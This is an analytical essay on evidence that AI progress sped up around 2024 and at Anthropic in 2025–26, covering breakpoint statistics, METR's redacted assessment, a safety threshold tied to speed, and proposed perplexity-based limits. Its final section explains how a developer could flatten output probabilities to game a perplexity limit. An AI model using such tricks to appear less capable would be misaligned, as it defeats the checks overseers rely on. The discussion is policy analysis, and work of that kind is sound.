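Epoch AI examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It then fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they met. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

The later rate is 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, so the data support a speed-up more strongly than they support a doubling. Two lines also fitted better than one after a standard penalty for the extra parameters, by odds of 13.5 to 1 on one criterion and 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. Those odds probably overstate the evidence for a bend, because the penalty treats the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, while searching thousands of dates makes it more likely that a bend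 will appear by chance.

Ho and colleagues tested how often such a search finds an acceleration that isn't there. In simulated data with steady progress, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. When every simulated model began to improve twice as fast, the method detected the change within two or three months with moderate noise. Even if the method caught every real doubling, someone who gave a doubling a 50% chance before an alarm should raise that to only about 72% afterward. The simulated scores depended only on capability, difficulty and noise, so the 38% does not include false alarms from changed conventions.

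On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new rate is 1.95 times the old one, just short of the factor of 2 they required for an alarm. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fits eight growth curves to earlier data and compares how well they predict later results. On three measures (ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests), the best option was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The result held across four ways of preparing the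 data, including one that keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Epoch AI has since extended the ECI comparison to 1 September 2026. It found growth of 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 points a year for the others.

The jump may explain why the earlier breakpoint fell in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. On the day of that release, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models. The earlier fit required its two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump and had to start the steeper line sooner. Epoch AI's two lines, if extended backwards, meet in February 2024. The breakpoint therefore does not reliably show when the cause began.

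Old and new models share enough tests to connect the two ends of the ECI scale, but outside Epoch AI's own tests, the models often ran in different harnesses. The settings also changed around the time of the break. Epoch AI lists three changes within a few months: more computing for each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and long chains of reasoning.

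Letting models think longer is partly a change in the test setup, although older models could not have used the extra time nearly as well. The speed-up is real for anyone who lets models think as long as they need, but it would probably be smaller if every model had the same token limit.

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's April report was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Its setup is restrictive, since a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The speed-up on the other measures may therefore come largely from looser setups. Epoch AI suggests instead that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. It also warns that about one year of results from before the reasoning models may be too little to reveal a break. The other three measures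 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

### Whether the measures confirm each other

Spencer Jones showed that the Earth's rotation was at fault by finding the same clock error in several bodies, in proportion to their speeds. A similar prediction is possible here. Ho and colleagues converted capability into time horizons with

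time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The logarithm of the time horizon therefore rises linearly with capability, so if capability starts to grow 1.85 times as fast, the logarithm should too. Epoch AI found that the logarithm grew 1.4 times as fast after October 2024. This is lower than predicted but within the interval of 1.3 to 3.1, so the two results are compatible.

METR's data are weaker evidence of acceleration when analysed alone. A reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that a straight line and three curved alternatives fitted the task results equally well but differed, mainly in their forecasts. AI would reach a 125-year time horizon between June 2031 and October 2033 on the straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on an accelerating curve.

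The apparent acceleration also depends on the unit. Until late 2024, the best models had time horizons below 30 minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that models need the least improvement to reach longer horizons. A more accurate conversion into minutes would therefore make early growth look faster and reduce the later acceleration, but it would not change growth measured in logits.

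The correlation between the two measures, with an R² of 0.85, also shows that both rise, but it is weak evidence that they sped up at the same time. The R² is higher than the median of 0.62 for predictions from single benchmarks, but any two measures that rise over the same years will correlate strongly. Suppose one series rises by 1 at each step, from 0 to 8, while another matches it up to 4 and then rises by 2 at each step, to 12. Their R² is 0.97, although only the second series sped up.

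ECI and time horizons also share most of their models, and time horizons now count towards ECI. If both trends steepened together, a fault in only one measure would be unlikely, but the cause would still be uncertain. When the Sun and Mercury showed the same error, astronomers concluded that their clock was wrong, because they had no reason to expect both bodies to speed up in proportion to their motion. In AI, greater ability should raise scores on many tests at once, but so should better harnesses or longer thinking time.

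A measure whose conventions stayed the same would be more informative. Of the two closest candidates, WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, while Meng and colleagues' study of LiveCodeBench found an extra gain on hard problems. It still seems likely that progress in programming and mathematics sped up during 2024, but nobody has measured how much of the speed-up would remain if harnesses and token limits were fixed.

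### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more recent claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

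METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not test the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its work, though the companies it evaluates give it access and free use of their models.

The main public evidence for a speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The table shows how much the estimated speed-up depends on the analysis.

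| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| A separate jump for the Mythos models, then a new slope | 1.63 times |
| Anthropic's public models on Epoch AI's index, to June 2026 | about 1.4 times |

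The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the shape of the scale. Brinsa reports that most of the other assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well. As with the invented series, if AECI spaces the hardest tasks too widely, the newest models will seem to have improved more than they did, and collecting more scores for those models won't reveal the error.

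*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the figure of 1.4 with other companies' models. This measures something different from the 1.9, because one company can speed up while the field does not. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later rise.

The apparent speedup could also come from a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models, and a single gain from size can look like a steeper trend over one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump with no change in speed could explain the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), an online commenter redrew METR's chart and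 found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. The unreleased models therefore make a jump alone unlikely, but a jump may still account for some of the 1.9.

Unreleased models have no public release date, so including them also means choosing how to date them. METR could use the day most employees got access. Suppose a company improves by 7.5 points every six months and releases each model three months after its employees get it. If an analyst dates the older models by public release and the newest by internal access, the last 7.5 points will seem to have taken three months, and the rate of progress will seem to have doubled. Using internal dates for every model avoids this error.

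Epoch AI's public index provides an outside check with a different mix of tests. Lines fitted to the Claude models that set a new Anthropic record on the index rise by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 19 points a year from then until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. The lines are fitted to only seven models in the first period and six in the second, most with scores uncertain by 2 points or more, and the index lacks the unreleased models that METR considered. The results support a speed-up at Anthropic but cannot distinguish a factor of 1.4 from 1.9.

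Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. In September 2025 its best public model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record. The record itself rose by 12.2 points between October 2025 and June 2026, or 18 points a year. But no model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by 1 September, and including the months from June to then lowers the rate to 13.5 points a year, about the same as before October 2025. Whether the field seems to have accelerated can therefore depend on whether we count a few months without a new record.

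Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing results for its older models under its current harness, since it controls access to them. It would also help to know how much its researchers use the internal benchmarks to guide training, because models may improve more on tests used this way than on others.

For now, outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for data on how it trains its models. METR was free to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the matter.

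The cause of the speed-up is even less certain than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

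In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling the pace of progress might require speeding up researchers about tenfold. She says this matches the polls surprisingly well, but the match adds little evidence because she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### A safety threshold based on speed

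These details matter because Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to the speed of progress. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It applies when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

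Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

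How much AI progress has sped up depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent growth with growth from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's chart is 29 AECI points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives a rate of about 15 for the earlier period. If the fastest sustained rate had been 18, recent progress would be 1.6 times as fast. Recent progress is at least twice as fast only if the baseline is 14.5 or lower.

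The consequences of being wrong should matter more than whether the estimate is 1.9 or 2.1. If Anthropic adds safeguards too early, it loses time and money. If it waits for a clear bend in the data, its models keep improving in the meantime, by about 7 AECI points every three months at the recent rate, compared with 4 at the old one. An estimate near 2 is therefore a good reason to prepare as if the company had crossed the threshold, even though the public evidence does not establish that it has. Choosing the baseline, the tests and the dating rule in advance would make it harder to pick an analysis that gives a convenient answer.

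### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits based on how capable models are, rather than on how fast they improve. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

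perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity avoids many of the problems that make benchmark trends hard to interpret. It needs no answer key, judge or agent harness, and it changes smoothly instead of jumping when a model first gets a whole answer right. Testers could run old and new models on the same recent, unpublished text, which none of the models could have memorised. Testers would still have to agree on the text and allow for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

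Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could game perplexity by flattening a model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right next token a probability of 80% every time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Lowering that probability to 50% would raise the perplexity to 2. The right token would still be the most likely one, so a model that always chooses the most likely token would give the same answers while appearing much further from the limit. Inspectors could prevent this particular trick by testing the model before the adjustment, but they would need access to that version.

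Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Such training can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would not prevent those gains. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of what models can do. But heavier reinforcement learning was among the changes that accompanied the 2024 speed-up, and a limit based on perplexity alone might have missed much of that speed-up.
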